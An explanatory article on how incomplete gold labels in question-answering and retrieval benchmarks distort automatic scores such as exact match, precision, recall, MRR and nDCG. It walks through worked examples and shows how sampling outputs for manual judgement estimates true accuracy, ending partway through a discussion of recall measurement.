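# Incomplete Benchmark Labels: Why Automatic Scores Understate Retrieval Systems and What Manual Judgement Shows

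## What do gold labels and automatic scores measure?

Researchers compare question-answering, search and recommendation systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of queries with a record of the answers or items that count as correct for each query. A program scores a system's output against that record, so nobody has to read the output. The record is usually incomplete. One question in Natural Questions-Open, a popular benchmark built from questions that people typed into Google, asks for an earlier name of Beijing, and the listed answer is "Peking". As Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, "Jicheng" is also correct. A system that gives that answer scores zero on the question.

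The entry "Peking" is a *gold label*, an answer, passage or item that a benchmark records as correct for a query. Automatic scores measure agreement with gold labels. How closely that agreement matches correctness depends on how people made the labels and how the scoring formula treats anything without a label.

### What the systems return

A question-answering system takes a question and returns a short piece of text, often a name or a date. A passage retrieval system takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages from a fixed collection called the *corpus*. A recommendation system also returns a ranked list, such as films or products, but takes a user's past behaviour as input instead of a query.

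Many question-answering systems have a retrieval system inside them. The *retriever* picks out passages likely to help, and the *reader* takes the answer from those passages or writes one based on them. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, express this as a sum. The score of a candidate answer *s* in a block of text *b*, for a question *q*, is

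$$S(b,s,q) = S_{\text{retr}}(b,q) + S_{\text{read}}(b,s,q)$$

and the system returns the text of the highest-scoring candidate. Their retriever had to choose among more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text, each with over 2,000 possible answers. Some systems have no retriever at all: a large language model can answer "closed-book", from what it absorbed in training.

A wrong answer may come from a retriever that missed the right passage or from a reader that misread it, which is one reason researchers often score the retriever separately. Scoring a reader requires gold labels that list correct answers, while scoring a retriever requires gold labels that list relevant passages. When a benchmark has only answers, researchers often score the retriever by *top-k retrieval accuracy*, which *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) defines as the share of questions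 for which at least one of the top *k* passages contains a gold answer.

### Scoring a short answer

The usual score for short answers is *exact match* (EM). It comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test in which the answer is always a stretch of text in a paragraph supplied with the question. For *N* questions, where the system gives answer *a* to a question with a set *G* of gold answers,

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{g \in G_j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{norm}(a_j) = \text{norm}(g)\big]$$

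EM is the share of questions on which the system's answer equals a listed answer after a light clean-up. The official SQuAD script, a copy of which Hugging Face hosts, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, drops "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. "The Forbidden City." then equals "forbidden city", but "Peking, China" still does not equal "Peking". Some punctuation differences also still prevent a match. For example, deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not equal "s block".

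The same script also computes *token F1*, which gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer and *R* is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The script keeps the highest value over all the gold answers. "Peking, China" scores 0.67 against "Peking", while "Jicheng" scores 0 because it shares no words with the gold answer.

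People do not reach 100% on exact match either. The SQuAD team collected at least three crowdworker answers to each test question, treated one as a prediction and scored it against the others. It matched 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches concerned inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Even when everyone reads the same paragraph, then, exact match partly measures whether people start and end the answer at the same word. Open-domain question answering uses the same metric, but the range of possible answers is wider because the answer may lie anywhere in a large corpus.

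### Scoring a ranked list

For ranked lists, the benchmark supplies *relevance judgements*, or *qrels*, a file of labelled query-document pairs. In a sample from NIST, the US standards institute, the row "1 0 AP880212-0161 0" means that document AP880212-0161 is not relevant to topic 1. A final 1 would mean that it is relevant. Some collections use several grades of relevance instead of a yes-or-no label.

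In the definitions below, rel*ᵢ* is the label of the item at rank *i*, and *R* is the number of items in the whole corpus that the qrels mark as relevant to the query. The suffix "@k" means that only the top *k* results count. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) collects these standard definitions.

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i$$

Precision is the share of the top *k* results that are relevant.

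$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i$$

Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the system placed in its top *k*.

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of the first relevant item}} \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\text{RR}_q$$

Reciprocal rank (RR) is higher the closer the first relevant item is to the top of the ranking, and items after it don't affect the score. A query with no relevant item in the top *k* scores zero. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average RR over the set of queries *Q*.

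$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives items more credit the more relevant they are and the higher they are ranked, then divides the total by IDCG, the total for a perfect ordering.

Suppose the qrels mark four passages as relevant to a query, and a system's top five includes two of them, at ranks 2 and 5. Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40. Recall@5 is 2/4, or 0.50. Reciprocal rank is 0.50. With yes-or-no labels, the system's discounted gain is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02 and a perfect list's is 2.56, so nDCG@5 is 0.40.

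Every quantity in these formulas comes from the qrels, which don't cover most of the corpus. An *unjudged item* is one that no assessor has looked at. Standard scoring programs count it as irrelevant, so a relevant unjudged item becomes a *false negative*, a correct item that is scored as wrong. The *hole rate*, Hole@k, is the share of a system's top *k* results that are unjudged. If eight of the top ten results are unjudged, precision@10 cannot rise above 0.2, even if all eight are relevant.

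### Where the labels come from

One way to make labels is to give an annotator a small amount of text and ask for the answer. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) showed annotators real Google queries, each with one Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked the paragraph that answered the question and, where possible, a short answer inside it. Lee and colleagues made the open version, the one with the Beijing question, by keeping only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarding the page. A system has to search the whole of Wikipedia, but the gold answers for each question still come from the single page that the annotators saw.

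Natural Questions-Open has only 1.2 gold answers per question on average, against 13.7 for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from the web. But a question can have many acceptable answers, even on a single page. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate a question about where blood goes after leaving the right ventricle and got 11 distinct correct answers, from "lungs" to a full description of the pulmonary arteries.

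MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset that became the main one for training and testing neural search systems, used the same approach on a much larger scale. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled about a million questions from the logs of the Bing search engine. For each question, Bing retrieved web documents, and software extracted around ten candidate passages from them. A human editor read the passages, wrote an answer and ticked the ones used. Those ticks became the relevance labels. The corpus contains the candidate passages for all the questions, 8.8 million in total.

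The editors did not have to mark every passage that contained an answer, only enough to write one from, and Bajaj and colleagues themselves call the annotation incomplete. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) report in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* that 6,590 of the 6,980 queries in the development set (94%) have exactly one labelled passage, and none has more than four. They add that the editors saw the passages as a set and apparently had no instructions to pick the best one. An MS MARCO label therefore means that one editor found the passage good enough to write from, although the official score, MRR@10, treats that passage as the right answer.

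A missing label means even less, because an editor looked at roughly ten of the 8.8 million passages for any given query. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) notes that the other passages entered the corpus because Bing had returned them for other queries. No editor compared them with the query in question.

*Pooling* uses many systems to find relevant items. Its best-known user is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation that NIST has run since 1992. Research teams run their systems on the same queries and submit ranked lists. For each query, the organisers merge the top *k* results from every list and remove duplicates. An assessor then judges each document in this pool without knowing which system found it. NIST's *English Relevance Judgements* gives a broad working definition of relevance, under which a document counts if someone writing a report on the subject would use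 any part of it. The organisers assume that documents outside the pool are irrelevant.

Since 2019 TREC's Deep Learning track has applied pooling to MS MARCO data, and its first two years used the same passage corpus, so the two ways of labelling can be compared directly. The figures come from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, and the last row is for an older TREC collection of news articles.

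| Collection | Queries | Judgements per query | Relevant items labelled per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO passages, development set | 6,980 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| TREC 2019 Deep Learning, passages | 43 | 215.4 | 58.2 |
| TREC 2020 Deep Learning, passages | 54 | 210.9 | 30.9 |
| TREC 2004 Robust | 249 | 1,250.6 | 69.9 |

Assessor time is limited, so MS MARCO covers thousands of queries with one label each, while TREC covers a few dozen queries with hundreds of judgements each. MS MARCO has no negative labels, so its number of judgements per query equals its number of relevant items per query. An editor who leaves a passage unticked has not judged it irrelevant. Pooled collections do record negatives, but they still miss relevant documents that no participating system ranked highly, which puts later systems of a new type at a disadvantage. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell,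 Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 round concentrated on building a more complete set of passage judgements.

The third source of labels is the record of what users did. A search company can treat a click on a result as a sign of relevance, and a shop or streaming service can do the same with purchases, plays and star ratings. To test a recommendation system, researchers typically hide some of each user's recorded choices, ask the system for a ranked list, and use the hidden items as the gold labels. These labels require no assessor time, but they are noisy. They also have gaps like those in MS MARCO's labels, which *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) compares to click logs for this reason. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item, never scrolled that far, or was never shown it.

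### Why nobody labels everything

In the 1960s, experimenters judged every document in their small collections against every query. Modern collections are too large for this. MS MARCO has about a million queries and 8.8 million passages, so a complete set of labels would take about 8.8 trillion judgements, as Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*. At one judgement per second, a single assessor working without a break would need some 280,000 years. The development queries alone would take about 62 billion judgements. Most of the pairs are obvious mismatches, but the few that are not still have to be found, and the method used to find them (a search engine, a pool of systems, a user's scrolling) determines which relevant items can get a label.

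*Label recall* is the share of all truly correct answers or relevant items that a benchmark has labelled. A system's recall is the share of the relevant items that the system found. Suppose 20 passages in a corpus answer a query and the benchmark has labelled two of them. Label recall is 10%, whichever system is tested. A retriever that puts eight of the 20 in its top ten has a true recall@10 of 40%. If exactly one of those eight is labelled, its measured recall@10 will be 50%, because it found one of the two labelled passages.

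Label recall is also harder to check than label precision. People can check whether the existing labels are right by reading them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had four experts do this for a sample of 139 paragraph-length answers in Natural Questions, and the experts accepted 90% of them. When the exercise was repeated for short answers, they accepted 84%. Checking recall means looking for answers that nobody wrote down. To get some insight into these missing answers, the team had to collect 24 more annotations for every sampled question, and even those cover only the one Wikipedia page that came with the question.

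## Why do missing labels usually lower a score, and when do they raise it?

Suppose a question-answering system gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and the gold labels recognise 70% of its correct answers. It earns 49 points for those. If the scoring program also accepts one in ten of its 30 wrong answers, it earns another three, and its score is 52%. In general,

$$s = p\,c + (1-p)\,f$$

Here *s* is the measured score and *p* is the system's true accuracy. *Label coverage*, *c*, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the gold labels include, and *f* is the share of its wrong outputs that the scoring program accepts.

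Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the usual correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to language models that grade answers, with *c* as the grader's sensitivity and 1 − *f* as its specificity.

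If the program never accepts a wrong output, *f* is zero and *s* = *pc*. The score is then too low whenever *c* is below 1. If *f* is above zero, the two errors pull in opposite directions and cancel out when the true accuracy is

$$p^{*} = \frac{f}{f + (1-c)}$$

A system less accurate than *p\** gets a score that is too high, and a more accurate system gets one that is too low. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a language-model judge overstates accuracy when it is below .75 and understates it when it is above. The formula gives a crossover of .75 when the judge's error rate on wrong answers is three times its error rate on correct ones.

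String matching has a much lower crossover. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) collected 7,500 answers from five language models on five question sets and had three graduate students mark them. Their matching rule was looser than exact match because it accepted any response that contained a gold answer. It still accepted only 11 of the roughly 2,300 responses that a majority of the students marked wrong, so *f* was about .005. With coverage of .5, the crossover would be at a true accuracy of about 1%, and string matching of this kind would give too low a score to any system above that.

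### Coverage depends on the system

Label recall is the same for every system tested on a benchmark, but coverage depends on which of the many correct outputs a system happens to produce. On the Beijing question, a system that answers "Jicheng" loses the point, while an equally accurate system that uses the more common name gets it.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed to calculate coverage. It studied questions about long PDF documents, where a chart's value often reappears in the text or in a summary. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark's gold label is a chart on page 7, but a chart and a sentence on page 34 give the same number. The team picked out 46 questions with such a copy on another page and checked whether each retriever's top page stated the required facts. Coverage is the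 score under the original labels divided by the score that also credits copies.

| Retriever | What it compares with the question | Original labels | Copies credited | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words on the page | 19.6% | 43.5% | .45 |
| E5-base | Meaning of the page's text | 19.6% | 39.1% | .50 |
| ColPali | Image of the page | 37.0% | 54.3% | .68 |
| ColQwen2 | Image of the page | 43.5% | 56.5% | .77 |

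BM25 and E5-base tie under the original labels, although BM25 is four points better. Copies matter only for these 46 questions, and over all 208 test questions the two ways of scoring differ by just 3 to 5 points. A language model made the annotations, and when two people reviewed a sample of 60 questions, most of the errors they found were copies the model had missed. The true coverage may therefore be lower still.

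In Badshah and Sajjad's study, coverage (the string-match score divided by the students' score) varies with both the language model and the benchmark. It ranges from .42 to .58 on Natural Questions and from .71 to .82 on TriviaQA, which lists far more gold answers per question. These figures are probably too high, because the students worked mainly from the reference answers. They would accept a listed answer in different words but might reject a correct answer that was not listed.

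Coverage also differs between systems on pooled collections, which have many more labels per query. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested rerankers, models that reorder the passages found by a first search, on the TREC 2019 Deep Learning passages. Of the top-ten passages, 3.9% were unjudged for RankLLaMA, an older reranker, compared with 17.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding. The team then judged these passages and found that 70.6% of RankLLaMA's and 86.8% of Rank1's were relevant. So about 3% of RankLLaMA's top-ten passages were relevant but counted as wrong, compared with about 15% of Rank1's. The judges had also built Rank1, and their leniency could account for part of the difference.

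### How a better system comes to look worse

Because coverage differs, the order of two systems can flip. Take *f* as zero and compare the following pair.

| | True accuracy *p* | Coverage *c* | Measured score *s* = *pc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | .70 | .70 | .49 |
| System B | .80 | .55 | .44 |

System B is ten points more accurate than System A but scores five points lower. B scores lower than A whenever its coverage is below .6125 (A's score of .49 divided by B's accuracy of .80). Published comparisons sometimes reverse in this way after people check the outputs.

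If both systems had the same *c* and the same *f*, the difference between their scores would be

$$s_A - s_B = (c-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

The gap would shrink, but the better system would stay ahead as long as *c* is larger than *f*. This is consistent with the advice in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC's evaluation of search systems for COVID-19 literature. According to the overview, comparisons are stable for most measures when the systems have similar numbers of unjudged documents. When the numbers are skewed, it advises researchers to require larger differences or use measures that tolerate missing judgements.

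Correcting both systems' scores by the same factor doesn't fix their order. Assuming a coverage of .60 for both gives estimates of .82 for A and .73 for B, which is still the wrong order. Each system needs its own estimate, which people can get by checking a small sample of its outputs. Fiedler found the same problem with language-model judges. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge's *c* − *f* was .09 for one model's answers and .38 for another's. Using the same error rates to correct both models' scores produced a seemingly confident estimate that the better model was worse.

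Missing labels also make a zero mean different things for different systems. With *f* at zero, the share of rejected outputs that are in fact correct is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

The share of zeros that fall on correct outputs is .41 for system A and .64 for system B. Some of that difference comes from accuracy alone. A system with A's coverage of .70 but a true accuracy of .90 would have .73 of its zeros on correct outputs, because it makes few real mistakes.

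Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, observed this pattern when they examined a convenient way to test whether a system declines to answer when it should. The rule treats a question as unanswerable from the five retrieved documents if none of them is a gold document. They applied it to four retrievers with nDCG@10 from .18 to .59, and a language model checked whether the documents contained the answer anyway. The answer was present in 28% of the supposedly insufficient sets from the weakest retriever and 72% of those from the strongest. In one case, the question was why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars, and the benchmark had labelled as a negative a retrieved document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose.

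The rule misclassified a smaller share of the strongest retriever's sets (13%, against 20% for the weakest) because only 18% of them lacked a gold document, against 72% for the weakest. But its "insufficient" verdicts were much less reliable for the strongest retriever. A lenient judge could account for some of this difference, so Kochergin and Konovalov had a model from another family audit 250 sets without seeing the labels, and it found the same trend. They also searched for near-verbatim copies of gold documents, which requires no judge, and found them in 1.6% of the weakest retriever's supposedly insufficient sets and 9.5% of the strongest's.

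### One ranked list, several metrics

The formula for *s* applies to any score that is an average of right-or-wrong verdicts, including precision. Other ranking metrics also depend on where the labelled items are in the list and how many there are, and missing labels affect them differently.

Suppose five passages in a corpus answer a query, but the benchmark labels only one of them. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) describes how this can easily happen in Natural Questions, where annotators were told to mark the first paragraph on the page that contains the answer, so later paragraphs that also contain it have no label. Now suppose a retriever returns three of the five passages, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the labelled passage is the one at rank 4.

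- **Precision@5** is 1/5, or .20, because the labels recognise one passage in the top five. The true value is 3/5, or .60. Coverage is 1/3, and .60 × 1/3 = .20, as the formula predicts.
- **Reciprocal rank** is 1/4, or .25, since the first labelled passage is at rank 4. The first relevant passage is at rank 1, so the true value is 1.
- **nDCG@5** gives the passage at rank 4 a discounted gain of 1/log₂5, or .43. The benchmark knows of only one relevant passage, so a perfect list has a gain of 1 and the score is .43. In truth the list earns 1 + .63 + .43 = 2.06 out of a possible 2.95, which is .70.
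- **Recall@5** is 1/1, or 1.0, because the retriever found the only labelled passage. It really found three out of five, or .60.

Recall is too high because its denominator also omits relevant passages. The two passages that the retriever failed to find are unlabelled, so missing them does not lower the score.

These results depend on which passage has the label. The next table repeats the calculation with the label on the passage at rank 1 and with the label on a passage that the retriever missed. The last column is the average over all five passages that could have had the label.

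| Metric | True value | Label at rank 4 | Label at rank 1 | Label on a missed passage | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | .60 | .20 | .20 | 0 | .12 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | .25 | 1 | 0 | .35 |
| nDCG@5 | .70 | .43 | 1 | 0 | .41 |
| Recall@5 | .60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .60 |

If the existing labels are correct, missing labels can never raise precision or reciprocal rank. They can only reduce the number of relevant passages counted or move the first recognised one further down the list. Recall and nDCG can move either way, because each divides by a quantity that also shrinks when labels are missing. For nDCG, this is the total for a perfect ordering. If the only labelled passage is at rank 1, for example, a retriever can get a perfect nDCG for a list that would score .70 with complete labels.

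If the labelled passages were a random sample of the relevant ones, recall would be very noisy for any single query but right on average. In practice, the sample is rarely random. With pooling, a new system that resembles the pooled ones will tend to find the labelled passages and miss the same unlabelled ones, so its recall comes out too high. A system of a new type can have its recall understated.

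### Which metrics are most exposed

Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, ranks the metrics by how much an incomplete pool affects them. Ren built a retrieval benchmark of 63,650 short passages from maternal health guidelines and 3,185 queries, and used a language model to judge relevance. The first version pooled the top ten results from three retrievers. An audit of 100 queries with a wider pool showed that this version had found only about half of the known relevant passages (a label recall of .49). Ren then widened the pool to the top 20 from six retrievers. The top 20 from five of these six reach a label recall of about .99 against the audit's list of relevant passages, but that list contains only passages that the pools had turned up, so the true figure is probably lower.

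Ren ranks recall as the metric most affected by missing labels, because pooling undercounts the relevant passages that recall divides by. Precision is too low for any retriever that finds relevant unjudged passages, and nDCG is moderately sensitive. Ren calls mean reciprocal rank and hit rate (whether any of the top *k* results is relevant) robust, since one recognised passage is enough. Ren argues this without an experiment, and the argument requires several labels per query. In the five-passage example, having only one label lowers reciprocal rank from 1 to .35 on average. If four of the five passages had labels, chosen at random, reciprocal rank would average .90, while precision would average .48 against a true .60. Reciprocal rank is a sensible choice for a deep pool like Ren's, but it can be far too low for MS MARCO, where nearly every query has a single label.

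Another approach is to avoid the unknown total altogether. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, compared several metrics by how well they predict the quality of an answer that a language model writes from the retrieved documents. If *n* of the top *K* documents are relevant, *N* documents are relevant in total and α is a weight between 0 and 1, two of the metrics are

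$$F = \frac{n}{\alpha K + (1-\alpha)N} \qquad T = (1-\alpha)\,n - \alpha\,\frac{K-n}{K}$$

*F* combines precision and recall, so it requires *N*, the total number of relevant documents. The team introduced *T*, which leaves out *N* and weighs the number of relevant documents found against the share of irrelevant ones. The team also tried nDCG and a version of *F* that replaces *N* with the number of relevant documents in the top 2*K*.

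No metric was best everywhere. *F* predicted answer quality best on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. *T* often did better on scientific abstracts and on single sentences from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. nDCG usually did worse than *F*, except on the abstracts when *K* was much larger than the number of relevant documents. No metric's rank correlation with answer quality exceeded .60 in any group of queries. The estimated total sometimes worked better than the real one when *K* was large, perhaps because relevant documents ranked near the top are more useful to the model. So not knowing recall's denominator may matter less than it seems for predicting answer quality. But *T* still needs a correct label for every document in the top *K*, and an unjudged document there lowers it just as it lowers precision.

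### Other errors that raise a score

Recall and nDCG can be too high even when every label is right and the program accepts no wrong outputs. The remaining upward errors come from *f*, the wrong outputs that get credit.

String matching commonly raises retrieval scores by counting passages that contain the answer string but don't answer the question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) defines top-*k* retrieval accuracy by whether a passage has a span that answers the question, but programs usually just look for the string. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a small manual check of 20 questions from Natural Questions for which a top-three passage contained a gold answer. In 30% of the cases, the passage gave no evidence for the answer. Yuan and colleagues found a worse problem with numbers when they searched long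 documents for pages that repeated a known fact. Only a quarter of the pages with a matching string repeated the fact, because a figure like "41%" can appear elsewhere with an unrelated meaning.

String search also makes the opposite error. For 46% of the questions in the same study, none of the pages that held the evidence contained the answer string. Counting string matches therefore still scored every retriever too low on the questions with copies.

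Long answers raise *f* in a different way. Many researchers accept a response if it contains a gold answer anywhere, since chat models seldom reply with a bare name. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) points out that this rule credits a response that names the gold answer only to reject it, as in "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when Hopper is correct. Mistral's answers were long enough for this to matter, so Tran had a language model read them in full. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, reports inflated scores when a model's written-out reasoning mentions the reference answer. The problem can be tiny, as Badshah and Sajjad found only 11 wrong acceptances in 7,500. Like coverage, *f* depends on the system and is likely to be larger for one that lists several candidates before choosing.

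Scores based on similarity can be much higher. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in context, and Badshah and Sajjad counted a response as correct if its similarity to the reference was at least .5. For GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, this gave 80.0%, whereas the students had accepted 54.0%. A sentence saying the Treaty of Versailles "ended" in 1919 is very similar to one saying it was "signed" in 1919, although they make different claims.

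Finally, the gold label may be wrong. A system then gains a point for repeating the error and loses one for answering correctly. The losses can easily outweigh the gains, because a good system will rarely make the same mistake as the annotator. Yuan and colleagues found wrong gold pages for 12 of 220 questions, in some cases because someone had used the printed page number instead of the page's position in the file. These errors lowered the retrievers' scores by 5 to 10 points. Careful annotation can keep both missing and wrong labels rare. For *MRMR* (2025), a retrieval benchmark, annotators also checked documents against related queries. A human audit of the best model's top results found that 2.5% to 3.3% were relevant documents labelled irrelevant, and at most 2.5% were irrelevant documents labelled relevant.

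## How does a small manual check estimate true accuracy?

People can estimate how many correct outputs the gold labels missed by reading a random sample of the outputs that the program marked wrong. For a question-answering system, the check has five steps.

1. A program scores every output, for example by exact match. The share that matches a gold label, *m*, is the ordinary benchmark score.
2. The researchers split the outputs into a matched and an unmatched group.
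3. They draw a random sample of *n* outputs from the unmatched group.
4. Judges mark each sampled output as correct or incorrect without knowing which system produced it. The share they mark correct is *h*.
5. The researchers assume that the same share of the whole unmatched group is correct, and add it to the matched share.

The estimate of true accuracy is therefore

$$\hat{p} = m + (1-m)\,h$$

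and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

$$\text{SE} = (1-m)\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

Suppose half of a system's answers match a gold label, and judges accept 40 of 100 sampled answers from the other half. Then *m* is .50, *h* is .40, and the estimated accuracy is .50 + .50 × .40 = .70. The standard error is .0245, so the 95% confidence interval is .70 ± 1.96 × .0245, or .70 plus or minus about .05. The system's estimated label coverage is .50/.70, or .71.

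Judging 100 answers drawn from the whole set would also give an estimate of about .70, but with an interval of plus or minus .09. About half of those answers would already have matched. An estimate from the whole set would need 350 judgements to be as precise as one from 100 judgements of the unmatched group. The table shows the 95% interval for both designs in this example.

| Answers judged | Sample from unmatched answers | Sample from all answers |
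|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± .07 | ± .13 |
| 100 | ± .05 | ± .09 |
| 200 | ± .03 | ± .06 |
| 400 | ± .02 | ± .04 |

Halving the error takes four times as many judgements. The advantage of sampling only unmatched answers grows with *m* and almost disappears when very few outputs match. The sample also has to be random, because the first 100 unmatched rows of a file may all concern one topic.

### Checking the matches too

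The estimator takes every match as correct. To catch false matches, judges can also read a random sample of the matched outputs. If they accept a share *g* of *n₁* matched outputs and a share *h* of *n₂* unmatched ones, the formulas become

$$\hat{p} = m\,g + (1-m)\,h \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m^2 g(1-g)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-m)^2 h(1-h)}{n_2}}$$

If judges accept 95 of 100 matched answers in the example above, the estimate falls from .70 to .675, and the interval is still about .05 either way.

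In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected enough human judgements to fill in every term. Crowdworkers rated 1,455 distinct answers that several systems gave to MS MARCO questions. The automatic metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. In the table, a score above .5 counts as a match.

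| | People judged it correct | People judged it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above .5 | 285 | 19 |
| ROUGE-L below .5 | 815 | 336 |

Here *m* is .21, *g* is .94 and *h* is .71, so the true share of correct answers is .76. The metric missed almost three quarters of the correct answers. Without the check on matches, the estimate would have been .77, so false matches had little effect. One false match came from a wrong gold label. The reference answer to a question about when a pregnant woman can feel the fetus move was "37 to 41 weeks", and two systems that repeated it got a perfect score.

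### Two published checks

*Language Independent Acquisition of Abbreviations* (Glass, Chowdhury and Gliozzo, 2017) applied the estimator to precision. Its systems collected abbreviations and their expansions from Wikipedia articles in seven languages. The gold labels came from Wikipedia's redirect and disambiguation pages, which leave out many valid expansions, so the researchers called the automatic score *pseudo-precision* and corrected it as follows.

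$$\text{precision} = 1 - (1 - \text{pseudo-precision}) \times \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}$$

The fraction is the share of sampled "errors" that really were errors, or 1 − *h*, so this formula equals *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*. For English, the team judged 200 supposed errors from each of two systems, 20 at each of ten levels of recall. Both systems were very accurate. Glass and colleagues concluded that much of the measured gain from their new features came from ranking an abbreviation's dominant expansion higher, since Wikipedia is most likely to list that one.

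Twenty judgements per level give only a rough curve. If judges accept half of the supposed errors, the interval is plus or minus .04 at a pseudo-precision of .80 and plus or minus .11 at .50. The wider interval could easily hide a difference between two good systems.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had far more outputs to check. To study whether language models hold facts that they fail to state, they sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models. A large language model acting as judge (an LLM judge) marked every answer that was not an exact match, and team members checked the judge by marking a sample themselves. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 16 correct answers. The team therefore sampled equal numbers from the answers the judge had accepted and those it had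 rejected, then scaled each result up to the size of its group. The table gives their figures for questions of the form "Who is X married to?"

| Group | Answers | Checked by people | Found correct | Estimated correct in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 669 | none | (assumed) | 669 |
| Accepted by the LLM judge | 2,887 | 135 | 129 | 2,757 |
| Rejected by the LLM judge | 311,324 | 135 | 0 | 0 |

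The estimated total is 3,426 correct answers, of which exact match counted 669, or about 20%. The estimate in the middle row is quite precise, with an interval of about 100 answers either way.

The last row is much less certain than its standard error of zero suggests. The formula gives zero whenever *h* is zero, but finding no correct answers among 135 doesn't prove that there are none among 311,324. A common rule is that if none of *n* sampled items has a property, up to about 3/*n* of the whole group may still have it, at 95% confidence. Here that is 2.2%, or almost 7,000 correct answers, twice as many as the team found in total. The team found no wrongly rejected answers in 540 checks across all four kinds of question. If the same rate applied to all four kinds, the limit would fall to about 1,700 answers.

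Most of the rejected answers were probably names of other people, so the number wrongly rejected may well be tiny. Gekhman and colleagues expect the judge's recall to be slightly below 100%. But a sample of 135 from a group this large can't rule out an error that would change the total, and the 20% for exact match is best read as an upper estimate.

### Why the same check cannot measure recall

Judges who read a system's outputs can measure its accuracy or precision, but not how many correct items it missed. If eight of a retriever's top ten passages are relevant, its precision@10 is .80, whether the corpus holds eight relevant passages or 800. Judging the whole top ten is likewise enough to compute the reciprocal rank of any query with a relevant passage in that list, but not nDCG, which also depends on the relevant passages outside it.

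Glass and colleagues argued that their measured recall was close to the true value because fewer than 5% of their gold pairs were mistakes. The low error rate shows only that the labels are mostly correct. The team also suspected that the labels favoured common abbreviations. Common abbreviations are probably easier to find, so the recall figures may be too high.

Sampling the unretrieved items at random rarely helps. If a judge read 1,000 random passages from MS MARCO's 8.8 million and found none relevant to a query, up to about 26,000 could still be relevant under the 3/*n* rule.

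Labelling a small part of the data completely does work. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) did this for links between sentences in different documents, such as a peer reviewer's criticism and the sentence in the paper that it concerns. It compared a retriever alone with a retriever whose suggestions were filtered by a language model. Annotators first judged only the suggested links, and they most often accepted those that both methods had suggested (77.7% for reviews and 68.6% for pairs of news articles). Based on this result, keeping only the links that both methods suggest looks like a good idea.

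The team then labelled every link in about 10% of the data, which gave 102 links for reviews and 80 for news, and measured recall.

| Method | Recall, reviews | Recall, news |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever with language-model filter | .59 | .77 |
| Retriever alone | .28 | .57 |
| Only links that both suggest | .26 | .54 |

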